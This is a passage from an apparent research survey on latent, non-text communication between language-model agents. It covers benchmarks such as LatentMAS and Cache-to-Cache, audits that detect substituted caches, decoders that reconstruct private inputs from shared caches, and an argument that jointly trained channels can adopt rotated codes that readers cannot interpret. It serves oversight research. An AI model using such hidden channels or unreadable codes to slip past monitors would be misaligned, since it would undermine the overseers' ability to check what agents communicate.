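| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

Messages helped most on MATH-500, the hardest of the three benchmarks, but more than half of the benefit came from the presence of a message rather than its content. For Qwen3-4B, mismatched messages raised accuracy by 8.33 points, and the right content added another 6.67 points (confidence interval 0.42 to 12.50). For Qwen3-8B, the confidence interval for the content effect includes zero. The samples are small, so the 10-point overall gain for Qwen3-8B amounts to four more correct answers out of 40.

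Even when problem-specific content helps, the receiver may not need a separate sender, because it could have produced the same content itself. To test this, Zhang and Emu had the receiver generate its own message through the same interface with a matched amount of computation. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 2.00 points lower with the sender's message than with its own, a difference that could be chance. So the receiver benefited from the right content, but there is no sign that it needed another agent to supply it.

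For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the sender's message raised accuracy by 10.00 points over no message, and the self-generated message didn't raise it at all. But the sender's messages about other problems also raised accuracy, by 8.13 points, so most of the benefit may come from something all the sender's messages share, such as the sender's role instructions, which are part of the cache.

Zhang and Emu also measured how much a message changed the probabilities of the first token in the receiver's response. For Qwen3-8B, these probabilities depended much more on whether there was a message than on which message it was. But large changes didn't reliably come with higher accuracy, so a message can alter the receiver's behaviour without improving its answers. Some runs on MATH-500 showed accuracy gains despite small changes.

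### Facts that only the sender knows

When a message's content has no effect on a benchmark where both agents see the question, the receiver may not need the content, or the channel may be failing to deliver it. Cheng and colleagues separated these possibilities by first testing LatentMAS on questions that the receiver couldn't answer alone.

The sender saw four invented facts, each linking a made-up name to a signal word. The receiver had to say which name went with a given word, so guessing would score 25%. Besides mismatched messages, Cheng and colleagues tested irrelevant ones, made by giving the sender a list in the same format that didn't contain the answer. They also replaced every number in the cache with zero. Each figure below averages three runs through 500 questions.

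| Model | Right | Irrelevant | Mismatched | Zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.7% | 22.7% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 24.3% | 11.1% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.9% | 22.7% | 13.7% | 9.3% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 85.1% | 24.1% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| phi-4 | 99.9% | 23.5% | 12.9% | 0.0% |

Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly with the right message, and between 23% and 25% with irrelevant messages, depending on the run. In four of the five models, mismatched messages, which came from a different problem, misled the receiver and pushed accuracy well below chance. Given a mismatched message, Qwen3-8B chose the option that was correct for the message's original problem about 64% of the time, compared with 21% to 23% for irrelevant messages.

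The content effect for Qwen3-8B is therefore 88.9 points, but part of this arises because the wrong facts lower the score. The model scores 75.7 points higher with the right message than with an irrelevant one. Both differences are far too large to come from the mere presence of a message.

The result also held when Cheng and colleagues put the facts into short paragraphs instead of a list. Qwen3-8B again answered every question correctly with the right message, and at most 7% of them with any of the other messages. The paragraphs followed a fixed template, so they were less varied than ordinary documents.

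*Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) used real messages between agents. Three Qwen3-8B agents each read different Wikipedia pages and passed on about a sixteenth of the positions they had processed, selected by how strongly the receiver's question attended to them. When the selection was based on an unrelated question about a small-business loan instead, the receiver's accuracy fell from 46% to 23%. This shows that the receiver depended on particular passages, but it is not a mismatched-message test, because the messages still came from the right pages.

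In these experiments, the receiver may be using the sender's encoded prompt rather than its reasoning. The invented facts are in the sender's prompt, so they enter the LatentMAS cache before the sender produces any latent thoughts. Cheng and colleagues also ran LatentMAS in a mode that discards the prompts and keeps only the newest latent thoughts. Accuracy fell to about 3.5% with both right and mismatched messages, as we would expect if the receiver had been getting the facts from the encoded prompt. However, only about 19% of the receiver's outputs in this mode contained a readable answer, so removing the prompts may have disrupted the receiver in other ways.

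### Standard benchmarks

When both agents could see the question, the content effect nearly vanished. Cheng and colleagues gave each model 500 questions per benchmark and ran them five times with different random seeds, which changed only how the receiver sampled its words. They used GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, and for Qwen3-8B also MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. They ran five of the combinations with no message as well, which makes it possible to calculate the presence effect:

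| Model and benchmark | None | Mismatched | Right | Presence effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 92.4% | 89.2% | 90.8% | −3.1 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 95.6% | 88.1% | 88.3% | −7.6 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.0% | 93.7% | 93.7% | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.6% | 97.0% | 96.6% | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 64.2% | 74.8% | 75.2% | +10.6 | +0.4 |

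The content effects for Qwen3-14B were also close to zero, at −0.4 on GSM8K and 0.0 on ARC-Challenge.

A small measured effect could mean only that a study had too little data to detect a larger one. Cheng and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test to check whether their data ruled out effects larger than 2.8 points in either direction. They chose that limit because Zou and colleagues had reported an average gain of 2.8% for LatentMAS over agents that exchange text. The data ruled out such effects for all seven combinations of a Qwen3 model and a benchmark, but not for the two with Mistral-Nemo-12B, though neither of those showed an advantage for the right message.

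The limit does not rule out small effects, and Cheng and colleagues found one. In all five runs, Qwen3-4B scored higher on GSM8K with the right message than with a mismatched one, by an average of 1.5 points.

Only 7 of the 500 mismatched messages on GSM8K came from a problem with the same answer, so messages that happened to contain the right answer don't explain the near-zero effects. The receiver was also connected to the channel, since random numbers with the same mean and spread as the real cache cut accuracy to less than 2%.

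*Close Enough is Nowhere Near* (2026) offers a possible reason for that collapse. According to the paper, a model without further training can correctly read only caches very close to those it would have produced itself. This is also why noise makes a poor control. A receiver that breaks down when given noise would seem to depend heavily on the message's content, even if any well-formed message would have worked equally well.

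On MedQA, replacing the cache with zeros is a misleading test of whether Qwen3-8B uses the message's content. Zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but a mismatched message lowered it by only 0.4. Of that 14.3-point difference, 10.6 points are the presence effect, which is the gap between a mismatched message and no message. The other 3.7 points are damage from the zeros themselves, since accuracy was that much lower with zeros than with no message.

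Much of that presence effect seems to come from answer format. With no message, the scoring program couldn't read 554 of the 2,500 answers, compared with 34 when the receiver got the right message. Among readable answers, accuracy was higher with no message (82%) than with the right one (76%), though the unreadable answers may have been to harder questions. Unreadable answers could also explain the presence effects on MATH-500, because Zhang and Emu cut off responses at 2,048 tokens and counted those without a readable answer as wrong. If any message, whatever it contained, made the receiver finish sooner, it would raise the score.

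### Why the two audits differ on GSM8K

Zhang and Emu found a content effect of 5.17 points for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, more than three times what Cheng and colleagues found. For Qwen3-8B, the estimates were −2.29 and 0.00. The studies agree better than these numbers suggest. For Qwen3-4B, the results of Cheng and colleagues decompose as

$$-1.60 = -3.12 + 1.52$$

which has the same signs as −1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17. In both studies, the right message did slightly worse than none and a mismatched one did worse still. They differ mainly in how much harm the mismatched messages did.

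Sample size probably explains much of this. Zhang and Emu used 100 problems and three seeds for Qwen3-4B, and 60 problems and two seeds for Qwen3-8B, while Cheng and colleagues used 500 problems and five seeds for each model. The number of seeds matters because the content effect is small compared with the variation between runs. In seven of the nine combinations that Cheng and colleagues tested, the effect's sign changed between seeds. An estimate of −2.29 from two seeds is therefore weak evidence that the right content does harm.

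The studies also chose mismatched messages differently. Zhang and Emu averaged four per problem and matched them for length, while Cheng and colleagues took one from a fixed partner problem in the same batch of 20. Some mismatched messages may do more harm than others, so the choice of partner could change the result.

Another difference is that Cheng and colleagues took their GSM8K problems from the training set. If the models had memorised some of these problems, a message would have helped them less. But when Cheng and colleagues repeated the Qwen3-8B experiment on 500 official test problems, the content effect was −0.64 points, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result for that model. They did not repeat the Qwen3-4B experiment.

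For GSM8K, the larger study gives the better estimate. It doesn't cover MATH-500, so it doesn't contradict the content effect of 6.67 points that Zhang and Emu found there for Qwen3-4B, though that estimate has a wide margin of error. A real effect on MATH-500 would make sense, because a receiver has more to gain from the sender's work on problems it often gets wrong.

### KVComm and Cache-to-Cache

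A receiver can use private facts only if the channel delivers them. Cheng and colleagues ran the same test with invented facts on KVComm, which passes on the cache from selected layers, and on Cache-to-Cache, which uses a trained fuser to connect two different models. The receiver was Qwen3-8B each time.

| System | Right | Irrelevant | Mismatched | Zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100.0% | 24.3% | 11.1% | 1.8% |
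| KVComm | 31.6% | 23.8% | 22.6% | 24.3% |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23.0% | 21.3% | 22.7% | 6.0% |

KVComm had a content effect of 9.0 points, about a tenth of LatentMAS's. It passed on only 11 of 36 layers, but Cheng and colleagues had chosen those layers using questions of the same kind, which should have helped it.

With Cache-to-Cache, the receiver did not do statistically significantly better with the right message than with a mismatched one. The fuser did affect the receiver, because zeroing the fuser's output lowered accuracy to 6%. Rewriting the facts as paragraphs didn't help, so the unusual list format is probably not the cause. A likelier reason is that both models normally read the same input, so the fuser may never have had to learn to convey facts that the receiver lacked.

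This result comes from one pair of models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 sending to Qwen3-8B, and that pair gains little from Cache-to-Cache anyway. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, tested the same pair on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The receiver got 617 of 742 right alone and 598 with the sender's messages. In a much smaller pair, a receiver with 0.6 billion parameters improved from 285 to 366 with messages.

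Some of that improvement may have little to do with the message's content, because any change to a model's input alters some of its answers, and a few will change from wrong to right. Li and colleagues estimated how many questions the receiver would get right if the better of its answers with and without a message were always picked. They then replaced the message with changes that carry no information about the answer, such as reordering the options or inserting a message written for another question, and adjusted for how many answers each change affected. In the small pair, these changes produced roughly 70% to 85% of the gain from Cache-to-Cache. In the larger pairs, Cache-to-Cache showed no clear advantage over them. The fuser may therefore convey some useful content to a weak receiver, but much less than the gain in accuracy suggests.

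### Agents trained to exchange messages

LatentMAS agents are not trained to communicate. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained channel between two diffusion language models. A *diffusion language model* starts with a masked answer and fills it in and revises it over several passes, instead of writing from left to right as most language models do. During this process, the sender compresses its internal state into four vectors of 128 numbers each. Gazzaev and colleagues trained only the parts that write the message and feed it to the receiver, and left the language models unchanged.

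One of their tests used QASC, a set of science questions with eight options, each of which depends on combining two facts. They gave one fact to each agent, along with some distracting statements. The receiver, a 7-billion-parameter model called Dream, scored 72.6% with no message, 80.8% with the right messages and 46.8% with mismatched ones:

$$+8.2 = -25.8 + 34.0$$

Gazzaev and colleagues use the word "presence" for the 8.2 points, which are the overall effect here.

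The content effect of 34.0 points shows that the receiver follows the messages, but does not show that it combines the two facts. Training favored messages that preserved the label of the right option, and every mismatched message came from a question whose right option had a different label. The sender may therefore be passing on little more than its preferred option, in which case a mismatched message would give the receiver a wrong option.

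Their experiments with substituted facts are more specific because each substitution implies a particular new answer. In one, a 0.6-billion-parameter model had to follow a chain of facts divided between two agents. When the researchers changed one of the sender's facts, the receiver gave the answer that followed from the new fact in 72.9% of cases, the same as its accuracy with the original messages.

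In another experiment, one agent was given one of ten slots to look up, and the other had the table of codes. The first agent had to request the code, receive it, and then answer. Dream did this perfectly, and when the researchers swapped an entry in the table, it gave the new code every time. That is a much higher rate than Cywiński and colleagues got by swapping values in continuous thoughts, probably because the receiver here had no other source for the code.

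The messages also had to arrive at the right time. In the table task, a single exchange just before the answer gave only 10.8% accuracy, because the agent with the table learned too late which code to look up. On QASC, however, a single late exchange scored higher than four earlier ones (87.8% against 80.8%). A receiver may fail to use good content because it arrives too late to act on, or because it arrives before the sender has finished its own work.

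### What this means for need and use

One prediction from the work on continuous thoughts was that receivers often don't need messages on tasks they can solve alone. The LatentMAS results largely support this. Message content added 61 to 91 points when only the sender had the facts, but at most 1.5 points in the large study of standard benchmarks. This fits the task dependence that Aswal and colleagues found within single models.

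But the invented facts differ from the standard benchmarks in more than what the receiver knows, so Cheng and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B the invented facts in its prompt as text, along with a cache from the sender. Qwen3-8B then answered all 1,500 questions correctly, whether the cache was right, irrelevant or mismatched. Without the text, the same mismatched caches had reduced its accuracy to 11%. The receiver evidently relied on the message only when it lacked a better source for the answer.

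That doesn't hold for the trained channel. On QASC, Dream answered 72.6% of questions correctly with no message and 46.8% with mismatched ones, so mismatched messages turned right answers into wrong ones on at least a quarter of the questions. Training a channel to deliver answers may teach the receiver to favour messages over its own answers. That would also make it easier for a faulty or dishonest sender to mislead the receiver.

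Another prediction was that the receiver may not use what a reader can decode from a message. The experiment with the facts in the receiver's prompt supports this. It used the same caches as the experiment without them, so any tool for reading a cache would give the same output in both. Yet replacing the right cache with a mismatched one lowered the score by 89 points when the facts were missing from the prompt, and not at all when they were included. The strength of a readout therefore can't show by itself how much a message matters to the receiver. Someone monitoring the agents would also need to know what the receiver could find in its prompt.

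## What can an outside reader recover from a latent message?

An outsider may be unable to read a latent message even when the receiver depends heavily on it. There are two ways to try. In *closed reading*, the outsider chooses a question beforehand, such as whether a message contains the number 30, and uses a tool to answer it. In *open reading*, the outsider tries to find out what a message is about without knowing what to look for. Oversight needs open reading too, because nobody can list every question worth asking in advance.

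Closed reading has worked well in the few direct tests on messages, though mostly in recovering information that was already in the sender's prompt. Open reading of hidden states or caches passed between language models appears to be untested.

### Task, role and correctness

*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, a study from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, analyses four agents that pass hidden states to one another while working on maths problems, multiple-choice science questions and code. The hidden states alone were enough to identify both the task and the agent's role almost perfectly, and a linear classifier could identify the task.

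Neither result is surprising, because coding problems look very different from science questions and agents usually get their roles from their instructions. A hidden state can pick up both the task and the role by attending to the prompt. An outsider could use this to sort intercepted messages by task and sender, but would still not know what a critic agent had criticised.

The hidden states also contained information about whether the answer was correct, most clearly in the middle layers. This signal was equally present in a single agent working alone, so its presence does not show that the agents were passing each other judgements about their work.

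The single agent has no partners but still shows the correctness signal, so collaboration can't be the source of that signal. The study concludes that the signal is a property of the base model. Similarly, the pause-token model showed the search pattern found in continuous thoughts without having a feedback loop, so the loop couldn't be the source of that pattern.

A monitor could still use this signal to flag doubtful answers, and a receiver might too. The control only shows that the signal isn't evidence that the agents worked something out together.

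The agents' states were also highly redundant with one another, despite the agents' distinct roles. This fits an ablation in *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS*, where removing all transfer between agents left accuracy on maths and science about the same or better. On code, latent collaboration beat a single agent, but agents that exchanged text did much better than both. When agents share a question, an outsider who reads one agent's states may therefore learn little more from the others'. Agents with private information would probably be less redundant.

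Finally, most of the representation space was effectively unused. This casts doubt on Zou and colleagues' estimate of how much one latent thought can hold, which assumes that all the thought's features vary independently. If "unused" means that the states hardly vary along a direction, an outside reader still can't safely ignore that direction. It could affect the output, just as a small part of a Coconut thought can have most of the influence on the output.

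### Attention and clusters in HyLaT

In *HyLaT*, Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe agents that send partly latent messages, each with six continuous vectors for the reasoning followed by a short text with the conclusion. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama to produce such messages, using an alignment loss taken from CODI, and then trained agents to respond to one another. Anyone can read the conclusions, so an outside reader only has to work out what the six vectors contain.

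In one debate, the agents had to say how others would feel about a man called Jordan, who hugs people whether he knows them or not. Attention patterns show that in the first round, an agent producing its first vector attended mostly to words from the question and instructions. In the second round, it attended mostly to the other agent's vectors from the first round. When it wrote its second answer, it attended to the other agent's text and to its own vectors.

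Mou and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that agents exchange information through the vectors, but they caution that attention patterns are not causal explanations. Their own example supports this caution, because the marker that opens the text is among the most attended tokens at all four steps they list, even though it is the same for every problem. Attention shows where a model could be getting information, but not what the information is or whether it affects the answer.

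Swapping in vectors from another debate would test this directly. Mou and colleagues instead added random noise to the vectors, and accuracy stayed stable until the noise became fairly large. They attribute this stability to the text channel, which they say protects the conclusions. But accuracy would also stay stable if the agents made little use of the vectors' finer detail.

Mou and colleagues plotted the last latent vector for problems from five datasets, in an analysis they describe as probing. The vectors clustered by dataset, although the model had never received dataset labels. Two directions accounted for 70.5% of the variation. They conclude that the vectors encode task-specific meaning.

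The clusters are weak evidence for that. The datasets differ in subject, wording and answer format, so a plain Llama might produce similar clusters, and Mou and colleagues don't report that comparison. Even if training did create the clusters, a reader could learn from them only that a message concerned a social situation rather than, say, a medical abstract, and would learn nothing about Jordan. Among the limitations, Mou and colleagues say that the latent channel "remains opaque" and that decoding its meaning is still very difficult.

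### Checking a cache against a public statement

A message's readable conclusion may not agree with its unreadable vectors. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this problem with the Calibrated Latent Reader, the small transformer they also used on CODI's thoughts. They connected two copies of Qwen3-4B through a cache relay modelled on LatentMAS. Both copies had the same public information, but only the sender saw a private log. The receiver got the sender's cache, and a public statement, which they call a commitment, named a route.

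In a simplified example of the audit, a public table assigns Team 2 to Route C, the private log indicates Team 2, and the public statement is "choose Route C". An auditor can work out from the table and the statement, without seeing the log, that the cache should contain Team 2. The auditor then asks the reader factual questions about the cache, such as which team it refers to. If someone has substituted a cache from an otherwise identical episode in which the log indicates Team 4, the answers won't match what the auditor worked out.

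The reader receives a compressed version of the cache, f(m), taken from 4 of the model's 36 layers. If $q_i$ is a question and $\hat{a}_i$ is the answer that the public information implies, the agreement score over k questions is

$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(\hat{a}_i \mid f(m), q_i)$$

The score is close to 0 when the reader assigns high probabilities to the expected answers, and becomes more negative as those probabilities fall. A probability of 95% for every expected answer gives a score of −0.05, and 10% gives −2.3.

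Wang and colleagues scored 1,000 untouched messages to decide how low a score should raise an alarm. They set the cutoff at the 50th-lowest score for a false-alarm rate of 5%, and at the 10th-lowest for 1%. As with the reader's answer sets, these rates hold only for messages similar to these 1,000.

The test of the audit used 2,000 groups of new episodes, with 16 questions per message. The table compares several readers. The first column shows how often each reader could tell whether a given fact was in the message, and the second shows how often it could pick the private value from four options.

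| Reader | Fact present? | Which value? | Swaps detected at 5% | Swaps detected at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message supplied | 50.0% | 25.3% | 4.3% | – |
| Linear probe | 67.0% | 46.2% | 21.8% | – |
| Two-layer probe | 68.3% | 45.5% | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Attention probe | 71.0% | 98.0% | 97.9% | 92.8% |
| Calibrated Latent Reader | 99.5% | 99.3% | 93.1% | 83.9% |

The Calibrated Latent Reader detected 93.1% of substituted messages at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% (measured at 5.07%) and 83.9% at a nominal rate of 1% (measured at 0.93%). Without a message, the same approach did no better than chance, so the reader's answers came from the cache.

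The simpler attention probe detected even more substitutions, although it was much worse at detecting whether a fact was present. It identified the private value almost every time, which may be enough to expose a substitution. As with continuous thoughts, the weaker probes recovered far less than was readable.

The Calibrated Latent Reader detected 28.7% of substitutions with one question and 72.8% with four, presumably because many questions don't distinguish the original fact from the substituted one.

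Even with these detection rates, the audit could raise many false alarms. If 1 message in 100 were a substitute, 10,000 messages would include 100 substitutes. At the 5% setting, the audit would catch about 93 of them but also flag about 495 genuine messages, so only about 16% of its alarms would be real. At the 1% setting, it would catch about 84 and wrongly flag 99, so 46% of its alarms would be real.

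### Why not ask directly whether they agree?

Wang and colleagues also trained the reader on a simpler task, judging whether the message is consistent with the statement, and it was right 51.0% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. When asked whether the message supported the chosen route, it was right 50.0% of the time. A classifier trained to distinguish substituted caches from genuine ones also failed, detecting 4.9% of substitutions at a 5% false-alarm rate.

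Wang and colleagues don't test why the direct questions fail, but the design of the task suggests an explanation. A substituted cache is an ordinary cache that contains a different fact. "Team 4" is consistent with some statements and inconsistent with others, so a swap can't be detected from the cache or the statement alone.

To answer the direct question, the reader would have to find the team in the cache, look up its route in the public table and compare that route with the statement. It would have to learn all three steps from only the labels "consistent" and "inconsistent". The reader may also have lacked a usable copy of the table, because the compression averages the public part of the cache into one vector per layer. With factual questions, the reader only has to find the team, because a few lines of ordinary code can compute the expected answer from the table and the statement.

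Compression has another cost, which is that any compressed reading leaves some directions of the message unseen.

Factual questions also limit where the audit can be used, because someone has to work out what the message should contain. This is easy when a table links teams to routes, but much harder when an agent states that it will write secure code, because no short list of facts follows from that statement.

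### Facts from the prompt, not reasoning

The audit recovered what the sender had read rather than what it had worked out. When Wang and colleagues gave the reader only the part of the cache that covered the private log, it identified the private value 99.9% of the time, but accuracy fell to 2.5% when they removed that part. The value was therefore stored in the part of the cache where the sender had encoded its prompt.

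This shows that an outsider with the right tool can read private facts from an untrained agent's cache. It doesn't test the stronger prediction that intermediate results are also readable. The audit also doesn't check whether the sender reasoned correctly, because the cache and the statement can match even when the sender's final answer is wrong.

The experiment is also another example of a message containing decodable information that the receiver hardly uses. The reader could identify the private value more than 99% of the time, yet the message raised the receiver's accuracy only from 23.0% to 28.7%. The message still had some effect, since changing the private fact shifted the probability of the receiver's target answer by 13.8 points. When Wang and colleagues used a receiver that only had to look up the value, its accuracy was 93% with the right message, 27% with none and 26% with a mismatched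 one.

The conditions favoured the auditor. The episodes were synthetic, the public statements followed three templates, and the researchers made the substitutions themselves, so no agent was trying to mislead anyone. Unfamiliar wording alone lowered the reader's accuracy at detecting whether a fact was present from 99.5% to 88.4%. On HiddenBench, a separate benchmark, the reader identified the private value only 43.6% of the time, though that test had six independent groups of cases.

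### Reconstructing private inputs

Privacy research offers further evidence that caches reveal what a sender has read. In *LCGuard*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct each agent's private input from the caches that agents shared. The attacker knows the model family and sees the caches, but does not see the private inputs during the attack. Reconstruction is closer to open reading than choosing among four options is, because the decoder has to produce the content itself. But the decoder is still trained beforehand to recover a particular kind of content.

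The table shows attack success rates for unprotected LatentMAS caches passed along a chain of agents. PrivacyLens and AgentLeak are benchmarks for privacy violations by AI agents.

| Model | PrivacyLens, 4 agents | AgentLeak, 3 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.1% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.5% | 89.5% |

A decoder might guess some private inputs without a message, for example because people in similar situations have similar secrets. Asif and colleagues therefore define leakage as the improvement over the best guess possible without a message:

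$$\text{leakage} = L_{\text{prior}} - L_{\text{rec}}$$

Here $L_{\text{prior}}$ is the decoder's error without any message, and $L_{\text{rec}}$ is its error with one. The paper also reports a measure of reconstruction difficulty, which rises as the decoder's performance approaches guessing. For Qwen3-4B on PrivacyLens, this measure was 0.31 for unprotected caches and 0.79 for caches with noise added as a defence. The unprotected caches therefore helped the decoder substantially.

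Reading the agents' text would not have revealed this leakage, because an agent can appear to protect private information in its text while passing it on in its cache. PrivAct, one of the defences tested, constrains agents' behaviour to keep such information private. It raised Qwen3-4B's privacy score on PrivacyLens from 0.42 to 0.82, but the attack on the caches still succeeded 84.5% of the time. An overseer could also use such decoders, if it had caches with known private inputs to train them on.

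### Can anyone say what a message is about?

None of these readers could describe a message unless someone first specified what to look for. The logit lens doesn't require this, because it lists whichever tokens score highest. *Activation describers* go further by using a language model to put a hidden state into words. Patchscopes and SelfIE, two early methods, insert the state into a language model and prompt the model to explain it. LatentQA and Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are other examples.

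Researchers have used open reading with some success inside single models. *LatentRAG* (2026) presents a model that searches for documents while answering a question and keeps both its thoughts and its search queries in latent form. The logit lens showed words related to the first query in the first step's vectors, and words related to the second query and then the final answer in later ones, although training didn't explicitly tie the vectors to the vocabulary. Some vectors seemed to encode a whole name, such as William Goldman, which would take several tokens in text. This is the closest case to an openly read message because the queries go to a search component, though that component isn't another reasoning agent.

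*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) presents a method that produces readable paragraphs from the activations of a model that writes its reasoning in encoded text. At each position, the method takes the top logit lens token from a fairly late layer. It drops repeated words and low-scoring tokens, then has a small Llama model turn the remaining tokens into English. This works because the model's intermediate layers still represent the reasoning in English, even when its output is encoded.

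As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the logit lens or an activation describer to hidden states or caches that one language model agent sends another. CIPHER's messages are a partial exception because they are mixed token embeddings that people can look up. Wang and colleagues used a LatentQA describer on CODI's thoughts but not on their cache messages, and even on CODI's thoughts it answered set questions instead of giving open descriptions.

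Results with Patchscopes suggest that open reading may not work without training. When applied to the latent thoughts of a GPT-2 model trained with CODI, Patchscopes picked the model's final answer from four options 24.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But the method relies on the source model to interpret its own states, and GPT-2 may be too weak for that. A larger model might do better with its own messages.

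Unlike the logit lens, describers can also add information from their own knowledge. Suppose that a message about Carmen's puzzles contains only "crossword", "10 minutes" and "3". A capable describer might report that the agent has worked out a total of 30 minutes, because the describer can do the multiplication itself. That total would be correct, but it wouldn't be in the message. The small Llama that turns logit lens tokens into English could make the same kind of error. Wang and colleagues also mention this problem, and call for controls that separate the information in the states from what the reader already knows.

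Researchers could run such a control by giving the describer the right message, no message or a mismatched one, as they do with receivers. If the describer still mentioned 30 without the right message, mentioning 30 would not be evidence that it had read anything. Invented facts like those in Cheng and colleagues' experiments would make a stricter test, because no describer could guess them. To test whether the describer could recover reasoning, researchers would also need the correct description to include something the sender worked out that wasn't in its prompt.

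Gazzaev and colleagues argue that researchers can test whether vectors carry content that affects decisions by substituting messages, without translating the vectors into sentences. This avoids the describer's problem, but it is still a form of closed reading because someone has to choose which fact to replace. An overseer could use it to confirm that a message contains a particular code from a table, but not to discover a plan that nobody thought to test for.

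## Does readability survive training, compression and different models?

Most of the messages that outsiders have read came from agents not trained to communicate. When researchers train a sender and a receiver together, the pair can settle on any code that both can process, and the usual loss doesn't favour one that people can read.

### Rotating the code

Suppose a sender turns its input x into a message s(x), and a receiver r combines that message with its own input y. Let R be a rotation matrix, so that multiplying by its transpose $R^\top$ undoes the rotation. Now change both agents at once:

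$$s'(x) = R\,s(x), \qquad r'(m, y) = r(R^\top m,\, y)$$

The two rotations cancel:

$$r'(s'(x), y) = r(R^\top R\, s(x),\, y) = r(s(x), y)$$

The new pair gives the same output as the old one for every input, so any loss computed from that output is unchanged. But the logit lens applies a fixed output matrix $W$ to the message, so its scores change from $W s(x)$ to $W R\, s(x)$.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose W has the row (1, 0) for the token "30" and the row (0, 1) for "40", and the sender originally uses these vectors as its messages.

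| Rotation | Message for 30 | Scores for 30 and 40 | Message for 40 | Scores for 30 and 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | (0, 1) | 0 and 1 |
| 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 and 0.71 | (−0.71, 0.71) | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 90° | (0, 1) | 0 and 1 | (−1, 0) | −1 and 0 |

At 45°, the message for 30 gives both tokens the same score, so a reader could mistake one definite number for a superposition of two. At 90°, both messages read as 40. The receiver avoids these mistakes by rotating each message back first.

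Someone with labelled messages can learn the new code. At 45°, messages labelled 30 begin with a positive number and messages labelled 40 with a negative one, so the first coordinate tells them apart. More generally, if a linear probe with weights w works on the original messages, then Rw works on the rotated ones, because $(Rw)\cdot(Rm) = w \cdot m$. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so a standard linear probe needs no more labels than before. But unlike the logit lens, a probe needs someone who knows what the messages were about to label them.

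A reader can also look inside the receiver, where the rotation has been undone. When Wang and colleagues read the internal state of a receiver that had to look up a private value, they identified the value 99.5% of the time.

The argument shows that the loss allows unreadable codes, not that training produces them. These rotations don't change the loss, so it neither pushes a readable channel away from the vocabulary nor keeps it there. The argument also requires that both agents can change during training, since a frozen receiver can't adapt to a new code. If the same states must also produce words through W, rotating them would spoil the text, which may be one reason models trained on written steps have readable thoughts.

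### Recovering variables without labels

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, prove that under certain conditions labels aren't necessary for separating the variables behind agents' states. They assume that the combined states H of all the agents come from hidden variables Z, which they call thoughts, through an unknown function:

$$H = f(Z)$$

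Rotation causes the same problem, because RZ explains the states as well as Z does if f changes to match. Zheng and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by looking for the explanation in which the states depend on the fewest variables.

In their example, two agents choose how to get to an airport. One picks a car because of speed and luggage, and the other picks a train because of speed and punctuality. Each agent has two dependencies, for a total of four. If an analyst's variables were speed and two different blends of luggage and punctuality, each agent's state would depend on all three, for a total of six. The sparser explanation keeps luggage and punctuality separate.

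The proof assumes that f is smooth and invertible, and that the data vary enough to reveal which states depend on which variables. The recovered model must also reproduce the distribution of the states. Under these conditions, the model separates the variables that any two agents share from those that only one of them holds. It could still mix two shared variables, such as speed and cost, although comparing more pairs of agents may separate them. Because f must be invertible, the proof does not cover agents whose states encode more variables than the states have dimensions.

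The recovered variables have no names, so an overseer could learn that two agents both depend on variable 7 but would still have to find out that it represents speed.

Zheng and colleagues confirmed the recovery on synthetic data, where they knew the true variables. With real language models, they measured only whether exchanging the recovered variables improved performance. On maths problems, agents based on Qwen3-1.7B scored 93.0%, compared with 75.8% for agents fine-tuned to debate in text. This is evidence that the method is useful, but it doesn't show that the variables correspond to anything in the agents' reasoning.

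### Interlat's learned channel

In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues describe Interlat, a channel that a receiver has to learn to use. They tested it mainly on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding two newspapers and putting them in an armchair. The sender writes a plan, and Interlat collects the top-layer hidden state from which the sender chose each token. The receiver gets these states instead of the written plan and has 20 steps to finish the task.

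The states first pass through an *adapter*, a small attention layer and a projection that convert them into usable inputs. Without the adapter, the receiver's success rate fell from 70% to 4%. Training combines three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_S L_{\text{sep}} + \lambda_A L_{\text{align}}$$

The task loss rewards the receiver for predicting the correct response. The separation loss rewards it for responding differently to the right message H and a mismatched one $\tilde{H}$:

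$$L_{\text{sep}} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} \text{JS}\big(p_t(\cdot \mid H),\; p_t(\cdot \mid \tilde{H})\big)$$

Here S is the set of output positions, and JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical. A receiver could exploit this loss by producing odd words whenever the message is right. The alignment loss discourages that by pulling the receiver's predictions towards those the written plan would produce.

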